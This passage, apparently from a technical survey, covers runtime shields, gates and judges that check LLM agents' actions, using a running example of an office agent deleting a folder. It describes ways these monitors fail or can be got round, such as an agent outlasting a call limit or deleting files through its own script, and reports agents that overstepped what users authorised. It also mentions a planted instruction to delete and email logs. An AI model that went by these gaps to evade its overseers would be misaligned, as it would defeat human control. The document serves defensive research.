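| Folder present, backup expiring or expired | Wait |
| Folder deleted, backup live | Wait or restore |
| Folder deleted, backup expiring | Restore |

The agent can now delete the folder and free the space, as long as it restores the folder when the warning comes. This plan is better than any the first two shields could support, but it works only if restoring always succeeds. If the model leaves out a lost encryption key or an unpaid invoice, the approval is wrong again. The last row also creates a duty to act, which a filter can't enforce, as Dargasz's bridge example showed. The system would need some other way to get the folder restored.

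### Every real transition must appear in the model

For the proof to hold in the office as well as in the model, the model must include everything that can really happen. Let f be the function that turns a real situation into a state of the model. The condition is:

```
If the office can go from situation r to situation r'
when the agent takes action a,
then f(r') must be in T(f(r), a).
```

If the shield allows *a*, every state in T(f(r), a) is in W. The condition guarantees that f(r′) is one of those states, so the office's next situation also corresponds to a state in W, and the same reasoning applies at the next turn. The argument also requires that the starting state is in W and that every real loss is marked as bad in the model.

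The model can be rough. Alshiekh and colleagues' tank model gives only limits on how fast the water level can change. Including transitions that never happen in reality makes the shield stricter but not unsafe. Such a model is the "sound overapproximation" that defenders of guaranteed safe AI have in mind, and it is much easier to build than an exact one.

Weld and Etzioni assumed that nothing except the agent changes the world. A shield drops that assumption, which is progress, but it still assumes a complete model, so the modeller must list everything that colleagues, backup services and courts might do. Any event the modeller overlooks counts as impossible, much as an overlooked effect counts as no effect under Reiter's axioms.

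In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the shield, because the shield has to work only in environments that fit the model. Suppose that, under the first folder model, the shield observes that a backup has expired. The game moves to what they call a "paradise state", where the shield has already won and every action is allowed, so the agent could delete the folder whose backup had just expired. A shield that looked up the new state in the table would block the deletion. An engineer could also have the shield stop the agent as soon as an observation contradicts the model.

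The condition also covers the agent's own actions. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, built a shield that tries each tool call on a copy of the world model and runs it only if the result breaks no rule. In their main example, an LLM agent organises medical evacuations. It obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and amends the cargo list, whose free-text notes now mention ammunition. Each step is permissible alone, but the shield refuses the crossing because a marked aircraft may not carry ammunition. Kekatos and colleagues report that the shield's guarantee fails when the list of the agent's tools is incomplete. Similarly, a shield for an office agent that checks calls to the deletion tool would miss a script the agent wrote to delete the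 same files.

Building a shield has become much easier. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a tool that computes one from a model and a property in a few lines of Python. Pranger and Könighofer say that the tool handles the software and the user only has to specify the model, but the user must also write f, the function that turns observations into states. The tool can generate the model automatically for a family of small grid worlds because a program defines everything that can happen in them. An office has no such program, so an LLM extractor would have to supply both the model and f.

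The model also has to be small. The office agent's 50 fluents allow 2⁵⁰ states, over a thousand trillion, so engineers have to judge which features are relevant to the safety property and leave out the rest. They may also have to add some history. Cano and colleagues point out that a car one metre from a wall is safe if parked and lethal at high speed, so its position alone doesn't determine whether it is safe. Similarly, a rule that limits deletions per hour needs a count of recent deletions.

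### Shields that accept some risk

A classical shield blocks an action if it has any chance, however small, of leading to unavoidable harm. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replaced possible outcomes with probabilities. For each action, a program computes the lowest probability of a violation that the agent could still achieve by choosing well afterwards. The shield compares this risk with that of the safest action available:

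```
Allow action a if   δ × risk(a) ≤ risk(safest action)
```

The number δ is between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the agent must take one of the safest actions, at δ = 0.5 it may take an action up to twice as risky, and at δ = 0 it may do anything.

Jansen and colleagues tested this on the arcade game Pac-Man, with a model of the ghosts learned from watching them. These are the shares of games the agent won during 300 rounds of training:

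| Maze | Ghosts | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The shield covered only the next ten steps, which wasn't enough to stop three or four ghosts from surrounding the player. A longer horizon would have taken more computing time, and errors in the learned model add up over more steps. Jansen and colleagues say the validity of the computed risks depends only on the quality of the model.

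Their formula would not help with the folder, because keeping the folder has a risk of zero. For any δ above 0, the shield would block every deletion that carried any risk. The office would need a fixed limit instead, such as the 5 percent that Pranger and Könighofer use in an example.

Small risks add up, though. If the limit is 5 percent and each deletion has a 1 percent chance of losing something important, the shield allows every deletion. After 250 independent deletions, the chance of at least one loss is about 92 percent (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰).

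Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that δ-shields do not guarantee any overall level of safety, because they judge each step separately. They also prove that no shield can both keep total risk within a given limit and leave alone every agent that already stays within it. To apply their proof to the office, suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent will work on folder A or folder B. Deleting either folder would cause a loss, and the office accepts a 50 percent chance of loss. An agent that would delete only A is within the limit, as is one that would delete only B. A shield that leaves both agents alone must allow both deletions, so it would also allow an agent that deletes whichever folder it gets, and that agent is certain to cause a loss.

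When folder A comes up and the agent tries to delete it, the shield can't observe what the agent would have done with B. If the shield allows the deletion of A on some days and of B on others, it fails to stop the third agent. If it blocks either deletion, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit.

Heck and colleagues therefore offer several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the paths that didn't occur, and in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a classical shield. An optimistic shield assumes the best and blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its guarantee is weak. The most promising shields start strict and become more permissive as they process records of past behaviour, without exceeding the risk limit. Their main drawback is that they can need a great many records.

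### MENTOR: from a staff manual to a shield

Most offices have no model of their environment, but many have a manual, which *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turns into a shield for LLM agents. Its running example is a set of business travel rules. The agent must check the distance before booking anything, may not book a flight for a trip under 500 km, and may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat. Without a shield, agents often invented an urgent reason or never booked anything.

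Before the agent starts work, language models translate the manual into two kinds of formal rule. Rules about order are in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic:

```
¬book(x, y) W checked(x, y)           no booking from x to y until
                                      the agent has checked the distance
G (short(x, y) → G ¬flight(x, y))     after a result under 500 km,
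                                      never a flight from x to y
F booked(x, y)                        a booking must succeed
                                      before the task ends
```

W here means "until", except that the rule also holds if the check never happens. MENTOR tracks each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. Rules about the details of a call, such as the one on business class, go to the solver Z3.

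A program then converts the temporal rules into a game. The agent chooses a tool call and the environment determines the result, such as a short distance or a failed booking. Each position in the game records which requirements are still outstanding. A call is unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or makes breaking one later unavoidable. For example, ending the task is unsafe while the booking is outstanding. A call makes progress if it brings the agent closer to fulfilling a duty.

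The game needs structured facts, but requests and some tool results are plain text. Another language model, the labeler, turns the request into a record of the route, the class and whether there is an urgent reason. It also gives each plain-text tool result a label, such as "500 km or more", from a short list. MENTOR's labeler is therefore an extractor with a very small vocabulary, and all the later steps are exact.

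When MENTOR blocks a call, it returns the relevant sentence of the manual and suggests a call that would be allowed, for instance the same flight in economy class. If it can access the model's next-word probabilities, it can also intervene while the model is writing, by ruling out words that could only complete an unsafe call. This helped Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that often ignored written advice.

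Anand and colleagues report Pass^5, the probability that the agent succeeds in all five of five attempts at a task. These are the results for two commercial models with written advice:

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini, no shield | GPT-5.4 mini, MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5, no shield | Claude Haiku 4.5, MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
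| τ²-retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| τ²-airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

With standard errors of 5 to 8 points, some of the smaller gains could be due to chance, but all eight are in the same direction. GPT-5.4 mini completed 63 percent of the retail tasks at least once in five attempts with the shield, up only slightly from 61 percent, so MENTOR seems mainly to have made the agent more consistent on tasks it could already do. Even with the shield, it failed at least one of the five attempts on 60 percent of the retail tasks. That figure is not a violation rate, because the failures can include unfinished tasks as well as broken rules.

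The shield's quality depends heavily on the models that build it. On the operations tasks, an agent based on Qwen3 8B succeeded in all three attempts 64 percent of the time when Claude Opus 5 had translated the manual, and 68 percent when GPT-5.5 had. The figure was 34 percent with a translation by Claude Sonnet or Qwen3.8. Anand and colleagues conclude that strong translators are necessary, though on the retail tasks the same agent did slightly better with Sonnet's translation than with Opus's.

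A bad labeler can be worse than no shield. On the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks, the same agent succeeded in all three attempts 80 percent of the time with GPT-4.1 as the labeler, but only 2 to 7 percent of the time with five open models without special training. With no shield, it succeeded in all five attempts, a harder test, 33 percent of the time. The rules were the same in every case, so the labels must have caused the lower success rates. A small open model trained on GPT-4.1's labels did nearly as well as the commercial models.

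Nothing proves that the translation is correct. One model translates the manual into formal rules, another writes sample sequences of calls and marks each as compliant or not, and a program checks the rules against those marks. A third model resolves any disagreements. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is only some evidence of a correct translation. All three models read the same manual, so they could all misread it in the same way, a risk also seen in the studies of rule translation.

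MENTOR avoids much of the difficulty of modelling the world because its rules concern only tool calls and their results. If the office manual requires the agent to look up a backup's expiry date before deleting a folder, MENTOR can enforce that, but it has no basis for blocking the deletion if the manual doesn't mention expiry. It also doesn't model how deleting old_reports would affect the payroll report. Whoever wrote the manual has to make sure that the procedure MENTOR enforces prevents the harm.

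### What a gate can enforce

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) asks which policies any such system could enforce, however well built. In this theory, a gate decides on each action, which may be irreversible, before the agent takes it. Ray wants the gate to be sound, meaning that the agent never breaks the policy, and transparent, meaning that the gate never blocks or changes a compliant agent's actions.

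The first theorem assumes error-free predicates, so the gate always gets a correct answer to questions like "does anyone need this folder?". Under this assumption, a gate can be sound and transparent for a policy if and only if two conditions hold. First, every breach must happen at a definite point, after which nothing can undo it. Second, a program with a limited kind of memory, such as running totals for each recipient, must be able to recognise that point from the history. A daily limit on payments and "send nothing after the user withdraws access" both meet these conditions.

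In one half of the proof, the gate runs the program that recognises breaches, and it blocks any action that would cause one. The other half concerns a breach that happens at no definite point. Each step of the agent's behaviour could still be part of a compliant history, so a transparent gate must allow every step and therefore the whole breach.

Ray's example of a policy that fails the test is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The rule "tell the owner after you delete a folder" also fails. If the gate allows the deletion, the agent may never send the message, and if it blocks the deletion, it interferes with an agent that would have sent one. MENTOR partly solves this by preventing the task from ending while a duty is outstanding. However, it stops doing so after a set number of calls (25 in the tests reported above), so an agent can outlast it. An office that cares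 about the message should require it *before* the deletion, so that a gate can enforce the rule.

Ray also shows that checking a policy for obvious mistakes can be impossible. If rules can use two counters that go both up and down, no program can always determine whether the rules would ever block anything. A program can determine this for a more limited language in which totals only increase. That language still covers spending limits and withdrawn access, so an office would lose little by keeping to it.

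Assuming error-free predicates is reasonable for a sum of money but not for "someone still needs this folder", where the gate has to rely on a fallible judge. For such cases, Ray's second theorem shows that, given the available information about an action and a tolerated rate of missed violations, there is a minimum rate of false blocks that no rule or combination of models using only that information can beat.

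Suppose a language model sorts 1,000 old folders, of which people still need 100:

| The model's opinion | Folders people need | Folders nobody needs |
|---|---|---|
| Probably needed | 70 | 90 |
| Unclear | 25 | 270 |
| Probably not needed | 5 | 540 |

If the gate blocks the deletion of only the "probably needed" folders, it misses 30 percent of the needed ones and wrongly blocks 10 percent of the others. Blocking the unclear ones too reduces the misses to 5 percent but raises the false blocks to 40 percent. To miss none, the gate would have to block every deletion, because the last five needed folders look just like 540 unneeded ones. Asking the staff can improve this tradeoff because their answers are new information, but adding a solver after the model can't, however rigorous the solver is.

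Ray also gives a method for certifying that a gate's miss rate is below a chosen limit, provided that the violations it will face resemble those used to set its threshold. The certificate can be useless, because a gate that blocks everything also qualifies. Ray tried the method with 23 language models as judges, on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 that counted as violations. At a limit of 5 percent, the method set thresholds that made every model block everything.

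The small sample is probably a large part of the reason. Each threshold was set using half of the violations, 17 or 18. The method in effect adds one imaginary miss to the observed ones, so the lowest miss rate it could certify, even for a perfect judge, was 1 in 19, or 5.3 percent. An office that wanted a 1 percent limit would need at least 99 examples of harmful deletions, and it may not have that many.

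### The price of needless blocks

At a limit of 10 percent, one of Ray's judges, Gemma 2 9B, missed 1 percent of the violations but blocked 78 percent of the ordinary instructions. In a separate experiment, Ray ran an agent 949 times with a gate that blocked 78 percent of its tool calls. The share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4 to 18.0 percent. A gate that blocked 12 percent of calls lowered the share only to 24.3 percent.

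Such drawbacks are hard to predict from records of an agent working without a gate, because a block changes what the agent does next. Ray describes two agents that behave identically until a gate blocks them, after which one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. The office would therefore have to test the agent and the gate together.

Blocking calls may also keep an agent from finishing its task. Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with DynaGuard, in which a language model judges each call. In one airline task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it required a confirmation that the manual calls for only in other tasks. AgentSpec, which uses fixed rules, correctly blocked a business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest an alternative, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. By contrast, in Kekatos and colleagues' simulated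 missions, four out of five episodes with a refusal still ended in an acceptable outcome.

Blocking can cause harm as well as delay. Suppose the payroll report can't run when the disk is full, and colleagues may fill the disk at any time. If backups may also expire without warning, deleting old_reports could destroy the folder permanently, while waiting could leave people unpaid. If both outcomes count as bad and the agent has no other way to free space, the current state is outside W, and a classical shield has no action to allow. Pranger and Könighofer's tool then falls back on the least risky action, which requires probabilities that the office may not have. It would make more sense for an office to call somebody while there is still space.

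## Checking actions when the model is known to be incomplete

No office will ever have a complete model of its files, staff and obligations. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) call incompleteness inevitable in complex settings, whether a person wrote the model or a program learned it. A checker therefore has to work with a model that has unidentified gaps.

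Rare gaps add up. Suppose each action the checker approves has a 2 percent chance of a harmful effect that the model omits. If these chances are independent, then over 50 actions:

```
chance of at least one such effect = 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%
```

Omissions often have a common cause, though. If all 50 actions depend on one missing fact, the chance of any harm is only 2 percent, but then all 50 actions do harm at once. The average number of harmful actions is one, the same as when the gaps are independent, but different precautions help. If the gaps share a cause, one trial that the office can reverse may protect the other 49 actions, whereas a trial reveals almost nothing about them if the gaps are independent.

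### Limiting what the agent can touch

Engineers can build small environments in which a program records every change. The file system in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) puts an agent's edits and deletions in a staging area. The agent sees the files as if its changes had been made, but the real files stay as they were until the user commits the changes, which the agent cannot do itself. *Copy-on-Write Scoring* (2026) describes an equivalent for databases that stores the agent's changes in a separate table.

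In such a world, the checker can try an action and observe its effects instead of predicting them. Comparing the files before and after shows exactly what changed, so the frame problem disappears for the files themselves. Indirect effects also show up if they happen during the trial. In one test in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked a coding agent to run a database migration, and the command also deleted three tables. The automatic approval in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allowed the command because it matched the user's request. A trial run in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the command was blocked. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script. The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one.

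For old_reports, a trial deletion would show that one folder disappears. It would show that the payroll report breaks only if somebody ran the report in the copy, and it could not reveal the audit, because the accountant is outside the copy. Staging helps with the audit because the office can wait a year before committing the deletion. But the folder would take up disk space for that year, and the deletion was meant to free space. Moving the folder to cheaper storage would make more sense.

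Messages and payments have effects outside the small world. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds them in a queue until it has checked the whole task. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is routine, but the summary may reveal the key, and a check of the message alone could miss this. In 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while the researchers' adaptations of existing defences stopped 14.

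Once the queue releases a message, nobody can make the recipients forget it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes the same distinction: an agent's own memory can always be restored to an earlier state, but the outside world can only partly be restored. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a partial solution for databases, pairing each step of a long transaction with another that compensates for it, such as a refund for a payment. *POLAR* (2026) lists recent systems that do this for LLM agents. However, paying an employee's overdue wages does not undo a missed rent payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

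Small worlds also limit what an agent can do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that each new capability in a sandbox needs configuring, and that anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. An office agent that can't send email will avoid many mistakes but won't be very useful.

### Allowing for outcomes the logs never showed

If the office can't limit the agent's environment, it can add uncertain preconditions and effects to its model. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011) describes a method that lets a modeller mark some entries as merely possible. Each combination of real and unreal entries gives one complete model, so ten possible entries give 1,024 models, and a planner judges a plan across all of them. A checker that requires safety in every model will refuse a deletion with a suspected link to the payroll report, as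 it did under Reiter's axioms. This eases the frame and qualification problems, but only for the preconditions and effects that someone has marked as possible.

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, do something similar with probabilities. Engineers choose a few true-or-false facts, such as "the agent has permission to write", and list everything that could happen after each action in each state. An agent's logs then show how often each outcome occurred. Because logs are finite, the program doesn't take these frequencies as exact. It considers every set of probabilities whose total difference from them is at most β:

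```
β = √( (2/n) × ln( (2ᵏ − 2) × R / δ ) )

n   logged outcomes for this state and action
k   outcomes that could follow
R   number of state-action pairs with uncertain outcomes
δ   accepted chance that the logs are misleading
```

If the logs contain 1,000 deletions and no losses, with two possible outcomes, 100 pairs and δ at 5 percent, β is about 0.13. Shifting probability from "no loss" to "loss" changes both probabilities by the same amount, so the program must allow for a loss probability of up to half of β, or 6.4 percent. With 100,000 logged deletions and no losses, this falls to 0.64 percent. If the logs contain too few cases of an action, the program assumes the worst outcome on the list.

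The program next computes the highest probability of harm that any agent could cause within a given number of steps. It forbids actions one at a time until that figure is within the office's limit. The resulting certificate covers every agent that obeys the shield, so the office can replace its language model without repeating the work. It rests on five assumptions:

- The chosen facts and the action determine the probabilities of what follows, and nothing else in the history matters.
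- Harm is permanent.
- The agent can always stop safely by handing over to a person.
- The environment reacts the same way whichever agent acts.
- Every outcome that can really happen is on the list.

Stopping isn't always safe, for example when nobody is around to fix the payroll before payday. Apart from such cases, the first and last assumptions are the hardest to satisfy.

Baheri and Wei tested the method in a simulated file system, using 4,000 logged runs by a competent agent that never came near the hazards. One shield treated the observed frequencies as exact and certified zero risk, but an adversarial agent then caused harm in all 200 repetitions. With the robust shield, the adversarial agent caused no harm, and the shield forbade only 4.2 percent of state-action pairs. Baheri and Wei then ran seven agents, six of them small language models, with the robust shield for 150 episodes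 each. Some episodes included a planted instruction to delete the production logs and email them. Without the shield, the worst agent did harm in 84.7 percent of its episodes. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm, so the average rate of harm is at most 0.29 percent at 95 percent confidence. One model completed 39 percent of its tasks with the shield, compared with 3 percent without it, because after a block it went back for a confirmation it had skipped.

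The method clearly copes with a hazard that is absent from the logs, but that hazard was on the list of possible outcomes. If "payroll loses its data" is not on the list for deleting a folder, more logs won't add it, and Baheri and Wei state that an omitted outcome breaks the guarantee. The first assumption, that the set of facts is adequate, is at least partly testable, though a set that passes the test may still be inadequate. When they removed the fact that records whether the agent had obtained confirmation, a statistical test on the logs flagged 4 of 7 pairs.

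*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses learned probabilities more simply, without guarding against the worst case. Its monitor intervenes when the estimated chance of staying safe drops below a threshold. Prompting simulated household agents to reconsider cut unsafe behaviour by 65 percent and kept 80 percent of the usual task completion. Halting them cut it by 94 percent but left more tasks unfinished. Experts still have to define the facts and the unsafe states.

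### Several models with the same gap

An office could have three language models write the world model separately and approve an action only if all three versions permit it. This catches a mistake by one language model but helps much less when all three omit a fact that none of them had reason to include.

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program and a majority vote decides its output. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave 27 programmers one specification and found that their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, while about 115 would be expected if the failures were independent.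 Many programs made the same mistake when testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They measured the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, more than half of the single-program average came from one very bad program, which any two good ones could outvote. Voting could not remove the shared mistake, so the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

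Language models also share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on one set of tests, compared with 13 percent expected by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found in a small exploratory test that models from different companies could be confident in the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. A checker that stops an action when any one extractor predicts harm would catch harms that a majority vote would miss, but it would also raise more false alarms.

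Even that rule fails when no extractor has the evidence. Suppose each of three extractors misses 10 percent of harmful effects. If the misses were independent, all three would miss the same effect for only 0.1 percent of harmful effects. But if 8 percent of harmful effects, like the payroll link, appear in none of the files the extractors read, every extractor misses them, and the combined miss rate stays at least 8 percent however many extractors the office adds.

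Giving the extractors different evidence would help more. For instance, one could search the report's formulas while another reads the legal department's mail. For translating written rules, *FOL-Proof* (2026) provides a fairly independent check. A rule-based analysis of the sentence's grammar produces a second logical formula, and a solver compares it with the language model's formula. If the comparison is inconclusive, the system abstains. This check could catch a dropped condition, but not a legal hold that the sentence never mentioned.

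### Repairing the model after a surprise

A checker can also record an action's predicted effects and compare them with what happened, much as GRACE revises its rules after an adviser's correction. If the payroll report fails after the deletion, the model needs to change, but it isn't always obvious which part to change.

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, tested language models on 12 standard planning domains that earlier researchers had damaged by randomly adding or removing preconditions and effects. Each domain came with test plans, some of which should work and some of which should fail at a particular step. An older symbolic program looks for the smallest set of changes that makes every test come out right. The language models proposed changes directly. These are the best results at high reasoning effort:

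| Method | Match with the true corrections (F1) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic program | 0.49 | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, without seeing the tests | 0.87 | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, shown the tests | 0.82 | 92% |

The language models could use the names of actions and facts as clues to what the original author meant, while the symbolic program ignores names. But the models could not guarantee that a repair worked. On one domain, Thoughtful, both models in the table passed only 6 percent of the tests. The domains are public, so the models may have memorized some of the answers. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher recommend a combination, not yet built, in which a language model ranks possible repairs and a symbolic program makes sure the tests pass.

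The symbolic program passed every test but found only 41 percent of the true corrections. An ethical checker's model can likewise fit every observation and still be wrong. In the office example, the report failed once after the deletion of old_reports. That failure fits a law that any deletion breaks the report, but it fits equally well a law that only deleting folders the report reads will break it.

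Repair can fix a missing effect, law or precondition if the model already has the right fluents and somebody notices the failure. The models in this experiment could not add fluents, so a missing fluent for promises to clients would have stayed missing. The larger problem is that the first failure may already do serious harm, so it is much safer to learn from failures in a sandbox.

Brendan Juba, Hai Le and Roni Stern (2021) developed a more cautious form of learning that starts with strict conditions for each action. Their method relies on an action only if every fact that was true every time it worked before is true again. An agent that had only restored folders from recent backups would not count on restoring one from an old backup, even if nobody had mentioned expiry, as long as it had a fluent for the backup's age.

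### Asking somebody

The remaining remedy is to ask a person when a missing fact could change the verdict or when nobody could undo the action. Unlike the other remedies, this can supply facts that are in no file. But the trigger can fail, because the checker has to predict whether an action is reversible. A checker with no record that the backups had expired would have classified the deletion of old_reports as reversible and not asked anyone.

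Asking a person to approve every action works badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers saw a clearly dangerous command in an ordinary permission request partway through a coding session. Only 13.6 percent refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of such commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, in which a language model reviews each action, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The difference is very large, though Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than office staff would because they were not working on their own projects.

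The testers and the automatic check also tended to miss the same commands. According to the published counts, the testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that the check blocked (15 percent), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5 percent). A person who reviews what the check has approved therefore adds less protection than the overall figures suggest.

The kind of question seems to affect how people answer. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of requests to run a command but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. An office should probably have its agent ask rarely, and about things people know. Asking the accountant "Do you still use old_reports?" is better than asking the manager "Allow this command?", though the agent still has to work out that the accountant is the person to ask.

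### Direct judgment by a language model

The automatic check that did much better than the testers uses a language model instead of a formal model. The language model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, then decides whether the user authorised the action. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision.

Anthropic tested an earlier version on real cases, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases of overstepping, the true miss rate could be from about 8 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misjudged whether the user's consent covered it. A formal rule might not do better, because an extractor would have to decide from the same messages whether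 to record `consent(old_reports)` as true.

A solver has a clearer advantage when the verdict depends on combining several known facts, as with the hotel that starts a day before the flight lands. Zhou and colleagues compared FormalJudge with direct judgment on the records of seven agents, using Claude Opus 4.5 in both. These are average accuracies:

| Task | Direct judgment | Direct judgment with Python checks | FormalJudge |
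|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Users' constraints | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Fabricated results | 65% | 75% | 94% |

The comparison has a serious weakness because its "correct" answers were majority votes among three language models, each of which had judged every record directly three times. The table therefore shows that FormalJudge agreed more closely with this panel than a single direct judgment did, but it can't show that FormalJudge is more accurate than the panel. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of FormalJudge's remaining errors to the steps in which the language model breaks down the request and extracts facts.

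Other comparisons are mixed. *Lean4Agent* (2026) compared GPT-5.5's judgments of agents' workflows with checks in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The two largely agreed on tasks about understanding papers but agreed only weakly on software tasks. GPT-5.5's judgments on the software tasks were also a poor guide to how well the workflows performed, partly because it missed unstated information passed between steps. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, warns that proofs can also give false assurance when they are based on well-formed but unfaithful translations.

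Direct judges depend on their evidence just as extractors do. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, had seven language models judge finished agent runs, then hid some of the steps behind a single combined action or a report from another agent. About 31 percent of the verdicts that had been right became wrong or unusable, and restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5 percent of these. With steps hidden, judges that only gave a verdict tended to give wrong ones, while judges that first had to cite their evidence more often declined to decide, which is the safer failure for an ethical check. If an office agent deletes old_reports by running a script called clean_up, a direct judge could miss the deletion just as an extractor could.

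An office can also use both a solver and a language model. The solver would enforce the budgets, dates and legal holds in its formal model, and the language model would review the same action for anything the formal model lacks. The language model could hold back an action the solver had allowed, but it could not overrule the solver's refusal. If it raised false alarms at the rate Anthropic measured, it would stop about four in every thousand ordinary actions.
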